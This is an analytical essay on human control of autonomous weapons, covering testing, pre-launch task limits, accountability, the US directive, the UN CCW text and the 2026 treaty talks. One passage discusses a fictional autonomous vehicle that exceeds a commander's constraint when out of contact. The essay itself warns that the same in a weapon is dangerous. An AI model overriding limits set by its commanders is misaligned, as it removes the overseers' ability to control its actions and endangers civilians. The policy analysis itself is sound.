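Weapons limited to narrow tasks are easier to test. Schraagen would put more effort into testing weapons than into regulating them afterward. As calculated earlier, testers need about 300 trials without a mistake to show that software misclassifies no more than 1 percent of look-alikes. A drone that may attack one type of radar, in one type of terrain and two kinds of weather, would need 300 trials for each kind of weather, or 600 in total. Schraagen mentions the Saker Scout, a drone used by Ukraine that can reportedly identify 64 types of military object. Testing all 64 in five types of terrain and four kinds of weather would take 384,000 trials. Some results would carry over from one combination to another, but the difference would still be large.

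Lawyers benefit in the same way, because they can review a weapon for one use instead of trying to imagine every use. Both arguments depend on the tests resembling the battle. Schraagen quotes a warning that engineers can demonstrate almost anything "provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized."

Deciding before launch also makes it clear who made the decision. Carey, at the Lieber Institute, argues that people can be held responsible only for judgments they actually make. An operator who approves targets in seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature." A commander who classifies a map cell has time to think, though the argument assumes that the commander uses that time. Carey also considers a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions worse than none. That goes too far, since an operator who looks for ten seconds may still notice a bus.

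An order loaded before launch needs no communications link, so jamming can't interfere with it. But what the commander knew at launch must still be true when the weapon arrives, which is much more likely after 30 seconds than after three hours.

Limits on area, time and the number of attacks can also keep failures small. This works only if the limits still hold when the target-recognition software fails, so engineers have to keep the two separate. Even a small failure can be deadly, as it was in Zaporizhzhia.

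### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux proposes a policy based on several of these arguments. The American directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times, by Deveraux's count, without specifying what a commander must do before using an autonomous weapon. The proposed framework would fill that gap with four "pillars". The table applies them to one of Deveraux's three example missions, a hunt for enemy command posts and long-range rocket launchers.

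| Pillar | What Deveraux proposes | How it would apply to the hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Training and a formal qualification for people who plan attacks with autonomous weapons or operate them | Certified planners work at the headquarters running the attack |
| Authority | A rule that planning by a trained and certified staff counts as appropriate human judgment, with different ranks approving different weapons | Standing orders set out who may open an area to the weapons |
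| Restrictions | A checklist covering flight paths, areas, targets and time without human contact | The weapons search suspected enemy areas at set times, and return or destroy themselves if they find nothing |
| Accountability | Investigations of unintended attacks, and possibly a database of mishaps like the one for aviation safety | Staff track every weapon and report any that behave irregularly |

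In this mission, a headquarters has too few people and aircraft to cover every place where the enemy might hide its most important equipment. It watches some areas itself and sends autonomous weapons to search others.

The pillars would make it clear who authorized the search and what training they had, but they do less to ensure that the weapons recognize the right targets. Deveraux suggests that a weapon could look for tents with heavy radio emissions, but a field hospital may have both. A certified staff could follow every step and still send weapons that attack a hospital. Deveraux considers allowing attacks only on easily recognized targets, such as air defenses and tracked vehicles, but thinks this would make the weapons less useful. That limit seems worth accepting, at least until the weapons have a long record of hitting the right targets.

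### Whether control before launch is enough

Deveraux also argues that "a human is always in the loop," because people design every weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. But if the loop includes all of this, every weapon counts as under human control, and the standard can't help anyone decide which weapons to reject. Land mines would meet it, because people design them and choose where to bury them, and so would the quadcopters that reportedly attacked whatever they found near Bakhmut.

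Deveraux could reply that commanders can fail to meet the four pillars. In that case the pillars are the real standard, and the phrase about the loop adds nothing. A better test might be whether the commander could list, before launch, what the weapon might hit and explain why each item was a lawful target. A commander could do this for the photographed truck or the quarry, but not for the district.

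Schraagen argues that people can control an autonomous weapon because they set the bounds of its autonomy. Schraagen is responding to the philosopher Linda Eggert, who asks whether human control over such weapons is a contradiction, since a machine that decides more seems to leave people controlling less. In Schraagen's view, control and autonomy apply to different decisions: people control the mission, and the machine has autonomy only in carrying it out. Current weapons don't set their own goals, and commanders wouldn't accept one that did.

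Eggert objects that control before activation doesn't make control afterward unnecessary. People may program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, but the weapon later selects the individuals, and it may not be clear why it selected one person over another. Schraagen responds that nobody has tested such a weapon properly. That answers the objection if the weapon behaves unexpectedly, but the problem can also arise when a weapon does exactly what its testers expect. If the order covers any radar in the district, the weapon is working correctly when it attacks the radar next to a school.

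Schraagen also concedes that a commander may have to decide whether to use a system that another country has tested, perhaps under quite different conditions. So limits make control possible but don't guarantee it. A commander who sets wide limits has little control over what the weapon hits, even if the weapon was tested well.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter that shares the title *Meaningful Human Command* with Devitt's paper, propose that militaries speak of human command instead of human control. Devitt's advance control directives set out what a machine may do. Hepworth and colleagues want something looser, based on "mission command", in which commanders explain the purpose and limits of a mission and trust subordinates to work out how to carry it out. They argue that direct control depends on a steady link to the machine and wastes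 its speed. They accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, doesn't apply to machines, although a commander can have confidence in them.

In their fictional example, a driverless vehicle evacuates an unconscious soldier. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it later.

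This is sensible for an ambulance, because waiting could kill the patient. Hepworth and colleagues treat it as a success because the vehicle relaxed a constraint to serve the commander's intent. In a weapon, the same behavior would defeat the purpose of having limits. If a drone may stretch its boundary whenever it can't reach its commander, the enemy can loosen the boundary by jamming its communications. The American directive instead requires a weapon in that position to end the attack.

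Hepworth and colleagues would also let a machine divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. For weapons, this would make it harder to establish that the last machine in the chain was still following the original order. A weapon should treat the limits in that order as fixed, even where a human subordinate would be right to depart from them. The word "command" is still useful because it places responsibility with the person who gives the order.

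### Victims nobody chose

A commander who chooses a type of target may never see the people the weapon kills. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim."

One reply is that soldiers have long killed people they couldn't see. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) treats AI as continuing a trend that includes long-range artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons, and argues that it doesn't fundamentally change the moral structure. This is fair up to a point, but an artillery crew knows where the shell is supposed to land. The original objection therefore has little force against an order to attack the photographed truck, but a great deal against one that covers the whole district.

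It also fits Zaporizhzhia less well than Castellanos-Jankiewicz suggests, because the operators apparently chose a particular gas station as well as a category.

### Orders that no longer fit

Soldiers can also notice when an order has stopped making sense. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that soldiers in close combat infer intent and weigh context, while software only compares patterns. A child crouching by a road, for example, could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

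Ramos recognizes that his own experience is awkward for this argument. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorized them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were hurt, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

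Ramos thinks that software might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but that a person should still make the decision. The incident alone doesn't show that a person should decide, because human judgment failed. But Ramos learned about the mistake from a panicked radio call and immediately took responsibility. If a drone made a mistake while out of contact, people might not learn of it until much later, if at all.

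He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places, such as the open ocean or at high altitude. A supporter of task restriction could agree with nearly all of this and still want to keep the weapons out of streets and villages.

Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, consider whether a machine should itself refuse an order that seems manifestly unlawful. Stop conditions are a crude version of this, but a commander who wants an unlawful attack can leave them out. Manufacturers could build in a few refusals that commanders can't remove, such as refusing to attack any hospital on a list. That would help against some careless or criminal orders, but software couldn't reliably tell whether an army was using a particular gas station.

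### Crimes without intent

War crimes law poses a different difficulty, because under the International Criminal Court's statute a person is generally guilty only if they meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. If a commander sends a drone to attack a radar and it hits a water tanker instead, the commander probably neither intended that result nor knew it would follow.

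Heller (2023) replies that the same gap exists with human soldiers. A soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank hasn't committed a war crime either. On this view, the gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger, and Heller expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that the gap already exists but not that we have to accept it. Calling something a "mistake" can hide the failures of a whole organization. The analyst who estimated civilian deaths can blame pressure from the commander, the commander can blame the estimate, and software gives both something else to blame. Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison properly, because there are no good statistics on how often people attack the wrong target and because people and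 software increasingly make these errors together.

Some arithmetic supports Bo's focus on the whole organization. If each mission has a 1 percent chance of a wrongful attack, the commander of any one mission can honestly expect it to go well. Over 1,000 missions, the expected number of wrongful attacks is about ten, and at least one is practically certain. Whoever approves the weapon for all 1,000 knows that some will go wrong, although no commander knows which. That knowledge isn't a crime in itself, since armies also know that some of their artillery shells will go astray, but it is a good reason to place duties on the organization too.

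Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants states that use unpredictable weapons to have enforceable duties, and the companies that build those weapons to be liable. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that payments from a state can't replace punishing individuals, because reparation and punishment serve different purposes.

Fixing the task in advance can make a commander's knowledge easier to prove, though it doesn't create intent where there was none. Suppose testers warn that a drone mistakes water tankers for radars, and a commander sends it to a road full of tankers. If the warning is attached to the signed order, the commander would struggle to claim ignorance. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* attributes any accountability gap to institutional choices, and whether to keep such records is one of them.

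### Whether a machine may take a life

Some people would object to machines killing people even if the software never made a mistake. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres objects on moral grounds to machines that take lives without human control and judgment. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, takes Pope Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI literally and warns that automated force will do the most harm to the people least able to build or resist it. *Crimes of Dispassion* treats autonomous weapons as part of a longer history of systematic violence that includes colonial warfare and genocide.

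Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a more precise version by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. He argues that even in war, we have to acknowledge that an enemy is a person. When a weapon selects its own target, nobody has decided that this particular person should die, and Sparrow finds that profoundly disrespectful.

Another philosopher, Susanne Burri, replies that a weapon following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. The comparison seems irrelevant, because people build the weapon and send it to kill someone. Eggert has a better reply, which is that people often violate one another's dignity, so human control doesn't guarantee respect. Schraagen agrees but thinks that spreading control among many people makes it harder for one malevolent person to abuse it.

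Deciding in advance doesn't answer Sparrow's objection for most tasks. If the wrong is that nobody considered the victim, a commander can avoid it by naming one man and sending a drone to recognize his face, but Schraagen describes weapons that attack people by face recognition as "the real fear". If the objection is instead to a machine doing the killing, only a ban on using autonomous weapons against people would answer it.

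### Whether tasks would grow wider

A military might adopt strict limits in peacetime and then relax them in war by widening search areas, lengthening time windows and describing targets more vaguely. The ICRC already sees an "apparent military interest in loosening constraints" on where autonomous weapons operate and what they attack.

Deveraux's framework itself allows some of this. Deveraux argues that commanders need less certainty about a target when the enemy is overwhelming a position or the mission is about to fail. In another example mission, a swarm of small drones protects a unit from enemy aircraft while an operator supervises on a tablet. If the unit comes under attack, the commander may end the supervision so the operator can join the fight. Both allowances are understandable, but they remove protections when people are under the most stress.

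History includes both failures and successes in restraining new weapons. Bell (2025) cites unrestricted submarine warfare, anti-personnel land mines and "signature" drone strikes, which target people whose behavior fits a pattern, as warnings that new weapons can erode ethical and legal principles. But the Pentagon's leaders judged LOCAAS too risky to field. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how Britain's air force, after an urgent request in 2007, had its Brimstone missile modified to let a person select the target, because a version that found its own targets didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The ICRC points out that countries first restricted land mines and eventually banned anti-personnel ones completely.

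The pressure of fighting for survival may explain part of this. Britain wasn't fighting for survival in Afghanistan, whereas the countries that sank merchant ships without warning in the world wars often believed they were. If so, limits are most likely to fail in wars like the one in Ukraine. The evidence from that war is thin and mixed. A drone company says it never repeated its 2024 test, but a former defense minister has spoken of testing AI that selects targets in Crimea.

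To find out more, researchers would need the orders that one force issued over several years and the results of its attacks. Better software can justify wider tasks, so wider tasks alone wouldn't prove that standards had fallen. In the earlier model, the expected number of wrongful attacks in a half-hour search of 4 square kilometers was 0.095. If the area doubles and the software's error rate stays at 1 percent, the number rises to 0.175. If the error rate also falls to 0.5 percent, the number is 0.088, slightly below the original.

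| What to record | Sign that limits are slipping | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Area and length of each search | They grow after missions fail | They grew after testers measured fewer errors |
| Description of the target | "This truck" becomes "any truck of this type," then "any vehicle" | The enemy changed its equipment |
| Confidence the software needs before it attacks | Commanders lower it when the fighting gets worse | Testers found that the old setting rejected valid targets without preventing mistakes |
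| Emergency exceptions | Commanders use them routinely | There was one unusually long battle |

The order of events would be the best clue to why tasks were widened. If commanders widen tasks soon after failed missions, and before anyone has retested the software, military pressure is the likely cause. Armies keep most records of these events secret, so someone with security clearance, such as an inspector or a parliamentary committee, would probably have to examine them. A rule requiring new test results before a commander widens a type of task would also make widening under pressure easier to detect.

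### Approving each attack, or banning attacks on people

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls the case many people have in mind when they want a person to decide. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system detected what appeared to be an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the alarm was false and didn't alert his superiors. A system following a rule written in advance might have passed the alarm on.

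Keating nevertheless argues that the risks of AI weapons don't disappear when a person is in the loop, and the evidence on automation bias supports this. If the operator lacks a link to the weapon, time or independent information, a narrow limit set beforehand may protect people better than a hurried approval. Militaries can also set limits in advance and still require approval.

A ban on using autonomous weapons to attack people would remove some decisions from commanders altogether. According to Al-Monitor, the ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator can't adequately predict and those that target people directly. The ICRC (2026) would restrict the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. An ordinary gas station would be off limits under that rule, even if an army were using it.

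The ICRC repeated its concern on December 3, when its blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). One reason for the ban is the danger the weapons pose to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Another is that police might adopt them, as the ICRC warned in August, even though human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

A ban has an advantage over restrictions when an army is under pressure, because a commander can't gradually widen a task that the law forbids completely. But it protects fewer people than it may seem to, because a weapon that attacks the radar truck may kill its crew. Verification would also be hard, because a software update could let a drone that recognizes trucks recognize soldiers as well.

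### Control that varies with the mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini offer a position between requiring approval for every attack and relying on limits set before launch. They list five ways to divide the work, with the most human control first:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
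4. Software selects a target and attacks it, but a person watches and can stop the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks it within limits that people set beforehand.

By default, a person would have to select every target, with or without suggestions from software. Countries could agree on exceptions based on the mission, the place and how the weapon works. Human supervision with a veto might be enough for a defensive system that attacks only objects. Human approval might be enough for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas, and for targets that planners have already mapped. A weapon that loiters, learns or operates in a swarm would generally need more human control.

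Amoroso and Tamburrini want people, under any of these arrangements, to prevent disasters when the weapon fails, remain legally responsible, and make the moral decision to take a life. They generally reject relying on limits set before launch, because conditions may change while the state has no way to protect civilians it still has a duty to protect. But they allow for an exception when the area and time are so restricted that the choice of target is reliably traceable to a person. For example, they count firing several missiles at a particular line of tanks as a human choice, even though each missile may select which tank it hits.

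This exception matters a great deal for jammed drones. Once an operator has selected the radar truck, a drone that locks on to it would satisfy the default rule. An order to attack the photographed truck might qualify for the exception if the drone had only a few minutes and couldn't leave the quarry, but an order to search the whole district would not.

That seems roughly the right place to draw the line, although "so restricted" needs a numerical limit. Countries could set a maximum for the expected number of wrongful attacks per mission and require testers to show that a weapon stays below it. The model also offers some protection against tasks being widened, since a commander who wanted a broader task would need an exception that other countries had accepted. Its main weakness is that those countries have to agree on the exceptions, and an army that is losing a war may not wait for their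 agreement.

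## How national policy and treaty talks limit machine decisions

Countries haven't agreed on any such exceptions. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the limits on them come from the general law of war, national policies and sometimes software suppliers' contracts. In September 2026, government experts meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed on a non-binding text, but in November a larger conference failed to open treaty negotiations.

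### The American directive

The main American rule, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment entirely before launch, by choosing the weapon, place, time and type of target. American officials told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. Deveraux's checklist would narrow that flexibility.

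The directive is stricter about time and place, but it requires a weapon to stop or get more input from an operator only if the weapon can't finish its attacks within the intended period and area. For example, if jamming cuts a drone's link at 11:40 while it is still inside its area and its deadline is noon, it may keep searching for radars to attack for another 20 minutes without human contact.

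Most new autonomous weapons also need two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before they enter service. The directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they fire at objects;
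- supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels, again by firing at objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, though not the separate legal review, if the military need is urgent.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for jammed drones. A drone that locks on to a truck its pilot has picked doesn't need the senior review, while one that searches for radars does. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave the choice of target to people. That choice protects civilians less when an operator selects a whole group of vehicles, as with the CBU-105.

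The 2023 directive still seems to be in force. In July 2026, the Just Security article on the Pentagon's definitions argued against overhauling them, which would make little sense if a new version had already appeared. A law passed in December 2023 requires the Pentagon to report any change to Congress within 30 days.

The conditions around the directive have changed more than its wording. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, notes that Hegseth has called for the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed." The office that oversees tests in degraded states has lost about half its staff.

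### A five-second minimum

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive without a vote in Congress. In April 2026, ARI therefore proposed a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it wouldn't cover defensive systems that must react immediately. ARI wants human approval to be the default and full autonomy to be an exception for particular missions.

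ARI argues, in part, that experience with older weapons is a poor guide to newer ones. Aegis and Patriot follow explicit rules, so engineers can trace why they did something. Software that learns from examples can report high confidence in a wrong answer when the terrain differs from its training data, and the operator gets no warning. This is a good reason not to treat decades of experience with naval guns as evidence that a drone can recognize trucks.

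Five seconds is a very low minimum, however. An operator could spend five seconds on each request and still get through 720 an hour. The operator with 20 drones, whose 120 hourly requests needed two hours of proper review, could comply in ten minutes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Such a minimum would stop the fastest approvals, but it wouldn't give anyone independent information about the target.

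The five-second window would also do little for a drone without a link, since nobody could use it to intervene. ARI itself considers jammed communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, but also the situation in which mistakes are most dangerous, because people can't recall the weapon. A statute would have to specify whether the drone may attack when nobody answers. If it may, jamming reduces the rule to a short delay. If it needs approval, jamming stops the attack unless a commander has waived the rule, and commanders who expect jamming would probably ask for waivers often.

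Congress had not enacted such a minimum when ARI published its proposal, and ARI complained that Congress was moving more slowly than the Pentagon. So far Congress has mostly asked for information. A law passed in December 2024 requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In March 2026 a group of senators wrote to Hegseth about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties in Iran.

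### Limits set by suppliers

A company that sells AI to a military can write limits into the contract. According to ARI, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, wanted to keep safety guardrails in its dealings with the Pentagon in early 2026, while the Pentagon wanted to preserve the full range of uses. Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March. The disagreement mattered in practice because the military was reportedly using Claude, as part of Maven, in the war against Iran.

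Contract terms could forbid a customer from using a model in weapons that select their own targets, but they are a fragile safeguard. The supplier may not be able to see what the customer does on a classified network, and the customer can look for a supplier with fewer objections. Terms written for a large language model also wouldn't cover another company's small recognition program running on a drone's own computer.

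For a model like Claude, influence over the target list may be the more important issue. A term that covered only fully autonomous weapons would still let software propose 1,000 targets a day for people to approve.

### Ukraine and Britain

Ukraine's official policy forbids attacks like the one Kokhanovskyy described near Bakhmut, yet Fedorov has spoken of tests in Crimea. This is consistent only if the policy exempts tests, and a battlefield test can kill people like any other attack. The government has kept the choice of target with a person where it has been more open, as with its interceptor for Shahed drones.

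Britain's Ministry of Defence announced in 2022 that it opposed AI weapons without meaningful human involvement suited to the context. "Involvement" is looser than "approval," so the policy allows for decisions made before launch. This looser wording may also explain how a minister could insist both on having a human in the loop and on being able to remove the human.

British diplomats have been supportive but cautious in Geneva. On September 3, the British delegate wanted the text to be "legally and operationally sound," according to a machine transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A week later Britain welcomed the adopted report and asked for a new mandate to build on it. Unlike Austria, it didn't call for treaty negotiations.

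### What the United Nations text covers

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties whose protocols cover weapons such as landmines. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature," according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for 30 days over three years. It finished in the early hours of September 5, 2026, but its report is dated September 4 because the chair had stopped the clock.

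Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system." Aurel Sari quotes the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

This leaves the meaning of "select" unclear, so the chair explained on the last day how the group understood the word, according to a machine transcript published by the United Nations. A system counts as autonomous if people set only a category of target and the system works out which objects belong to it. The chair distinguished such a category from a "specific group of targets," such as a particular formation that the attack's planners have identified themselves.

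The chair's distinction resembles the one between the photographed truck and the district. An order to hit the truck in the photograph sets a target, whereas "any radar of this type" sets only a category. Using the CBU-105 against vehicles that the crew has chosen would count as a human decision, as it does for the Pentagon. The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify. Its operators chose a specific group if they had identified the propane tanks at the station, but a category within a very small area if they told the software to hit whatever tanks it found there.

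But the chair also emphasized that what matters is a system's capability, not its purpose or main function. A drone that can hunt for radars might therefore count as autonomous even when it is ordered to attack one specific truck. That reading would bring many drones under the rules, but whether the rules apply would not depend on a drone's orders.

Sari raises a related problem with the adopted text, which requires only that components operate together. Earlier drafts covered components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which excluded, for example, a military weather station that merely sends data to a missile battery. Sari thinks that some parts of a network where different sensors and programs contribute to each attack might now count as parts of a weapon and need a legal review. That could be awkward for armies, but it would also require a review of the software that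 writes target lists, which probably deserves one.

### Limits on targets, time, area and number

The wording changed repeatedly before adoption. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four earlier versions from December 2025 onward. The first, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), set out the limits in detail. It was a draft, and most of these provisions used "should", which made them weaker than obligations.

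Under the draft, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects. One way to do this is to limit the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" it undertakes by itself. States should also keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" and use it only against military objects. A closed-ended task has much the same limits, but the draft contains no numbers, so a government could call a task limited whether the weapon searched four square kilometers for half an hour or a whole province for a week.

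These limits appear to remain in the text in some form. On September 3 the chair described part of the paragraph on human control as essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, which called for limits on duration, area and scale. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticizes many cuts to the text but doesn't list these limits among them.

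The draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control." The adopted text still makes both necessary for complying with the law, but the word order seems to have changed. In the transcripts, the chair and Türkiye's delegate both refer to "control and human judgment." If that is the adopted phrase, "human" may describe only the judgment, and a government could argue that software may provide the control. Human Rights Watch reads the text as requiring human control, which is the more natural interpretation in a document about keeping people in charge.

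Before the group adopted the report by consensus, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the text not to require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being." On this interpretation, humans can comply with the text by making their decisions in advance. Other governments didn't necessarily agree, though the draft doesn't clearly rule this interpretation out.

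### After the link is lost

The December draft had no rule specifically for a weapon that has lost contact with its operator. One relevant provision said states should ensure that a system can't significantly change its mission parameters, including by learning during the mission, without human intervention. This would stop a jammed drone from extending its mission by an hour or expanding its area of operation. Türkiye's comment suggests that paragraph 36(d) of the adopted text is a later version of the same rule.

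Under the other provision, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. The "or" is a serious weakness, because a government could comply by fitting only a radio-controlled off switch, which an enemy's jammer would disable. The landmine rules are a better model because neither of the two mechanisms they require depends on anyone sending a signal.

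A clearer rule would specify what the weapon may do once contact ends. For example, it could allow the weapon to finish attacking a target that a person had already selected, but forbid it to search for another. Most drones with terminal guidance could meet that requirement.

### What governments removed

Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and some other countries weakened the text at the end of the talks. The final version covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier versions covered all international law. It no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

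Two of these cuts affect task limits directly. Engineers often set a weapon's target profile years before an attack, so rules that omit design and development don't cover that important decision. And a commander who doesn't know how predictable the software is can't estimate how many wrongful attacks the weapon will make during a search. The ICRC had argued in August that the predictability requirement helped implement the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

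The chair had already deleted a paragraph about manufacturing and transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. Some delegations objected to the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. In the September 3 session, the American delegate described the remaining work as a technical exercise in stating the law correctly, and pointed out that countries belong to different treaties. That concern is legitimate, but it doesn't obviously explain why the text had to lose its references to reliability.

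### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC explained its position at length in a paper dated December 2025. In August 2026, its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two paragraphs to cover the parts of that position missing from the UN draft. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that can be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase from the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict targets to objects that are military "by nature," such as military radars.

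Its example for the second rule is a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries soldiers but not once it goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon ordered to attack the bus while soldiers were aboard could arrive later and hit civilians. A tank is much less likely to change status before the weapon arrives. This restriction matters in practice for a drone that can't receive updates.

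The ICRC also worries that armed groups and criminals would acquire weapons designed to attack people. It considered the July draft good enough to start negotiations even without its two paragraphs.

The table applies the American directive, the chair's interpretation of the UN text and the ICRC's two paragraphs to the four versions of the radar mission.

| Order | American directive | UN text | ICRC's two paragraphs |
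|---|---|---|---|
| The photographed truck | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Probably not autonomous, unless the drone's wider abilities count | Permitted |
| Any radar of this type in the quarry | Autonomous; senior review | Autonomous | Permitted |
| Any radar of this type in the district | Autonomous; senior review | Autonomous | Permitted |
| Anything hostile in the district | Autonomous; senior review | Autonomous | Prohibited if the profile includes people |

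None of the three treats the quarry differently from the district, although the risk to civilians may be many times higher in the district. Only limits on area and time, or a separate rule on predictable effects, can distinguish the two places. The ICRC also supports such rules, but the UN text contains no figures for them.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

Support for a treaty grew during the talks. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's members to complete the text "with a view to future negotiations." According to Human Rights Watch, 76 countries wanted to negotiate by September 2026, including 70 of the CCW's voting members, or 55 percent of them.

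Russia opposed new rules throughout. Its delegate saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of preparatory talks in September. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each country to decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control. China favored developing the rules further and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

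The conference opened in Geneva on November 16. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter openly critical of the result, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, all the important words were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text.

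The majority then gave way step by step. A "protocol" became a "framework protocol," a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and eventually "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements." At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposed wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions." By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

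Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate probably matters more than the choice of the verb "elaborate". Experts who elaborate an instrument still have to draft and argue over its provisions, much as negotiators would. But they no longer have an instruction to prohibit anything, so a country can claim that a list of voluntary good practices fully meets the mandate.

Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. A single country can block the wording and, later, its legal status.

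Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law was enough and raised procedural objections. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward," while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

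Sources differ on the size of the majority. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the highest figure, but Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Being open to talks is a weaker commitment than support, and some of those countries might object to particular rules once they saw them.

Løvold concludes that countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Countries dissatisfied with the CCW's landmine rules did this in 1997, when they negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Neither Russia nor the United States could veto that ban, but neither has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could set a clear standard and put pressure on exporters, but it would probably not bind the armies that use the most drones.

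### Checking limits that outsiders can't see

Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles or look for mines, but a drone restricted to attacking one radar truck may look identical to one that hunts for anything hostile. The difference lies in the drone's software and orders, which someone can change within minutes, perhaps after an inspector has left.

Governments have resisted giving outsiders that information. On the last day of the expert group, Türkiye said for the record that nothing in the report should require countries to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. The December draft encouraged countries to share how they conduct legal reviews, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. It left each country to investigate possible violations through its own internal mechanisms.

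States have reasons besides avoiding embarrassment to keep a weapon's limits secret. An enemy who learned its target profile could build better decoys, and one who knew its deadline could hide the target until the deadline passed. A verification system therefore has to show whether a limit existed without disclosing the limit while the weapon is still in use.

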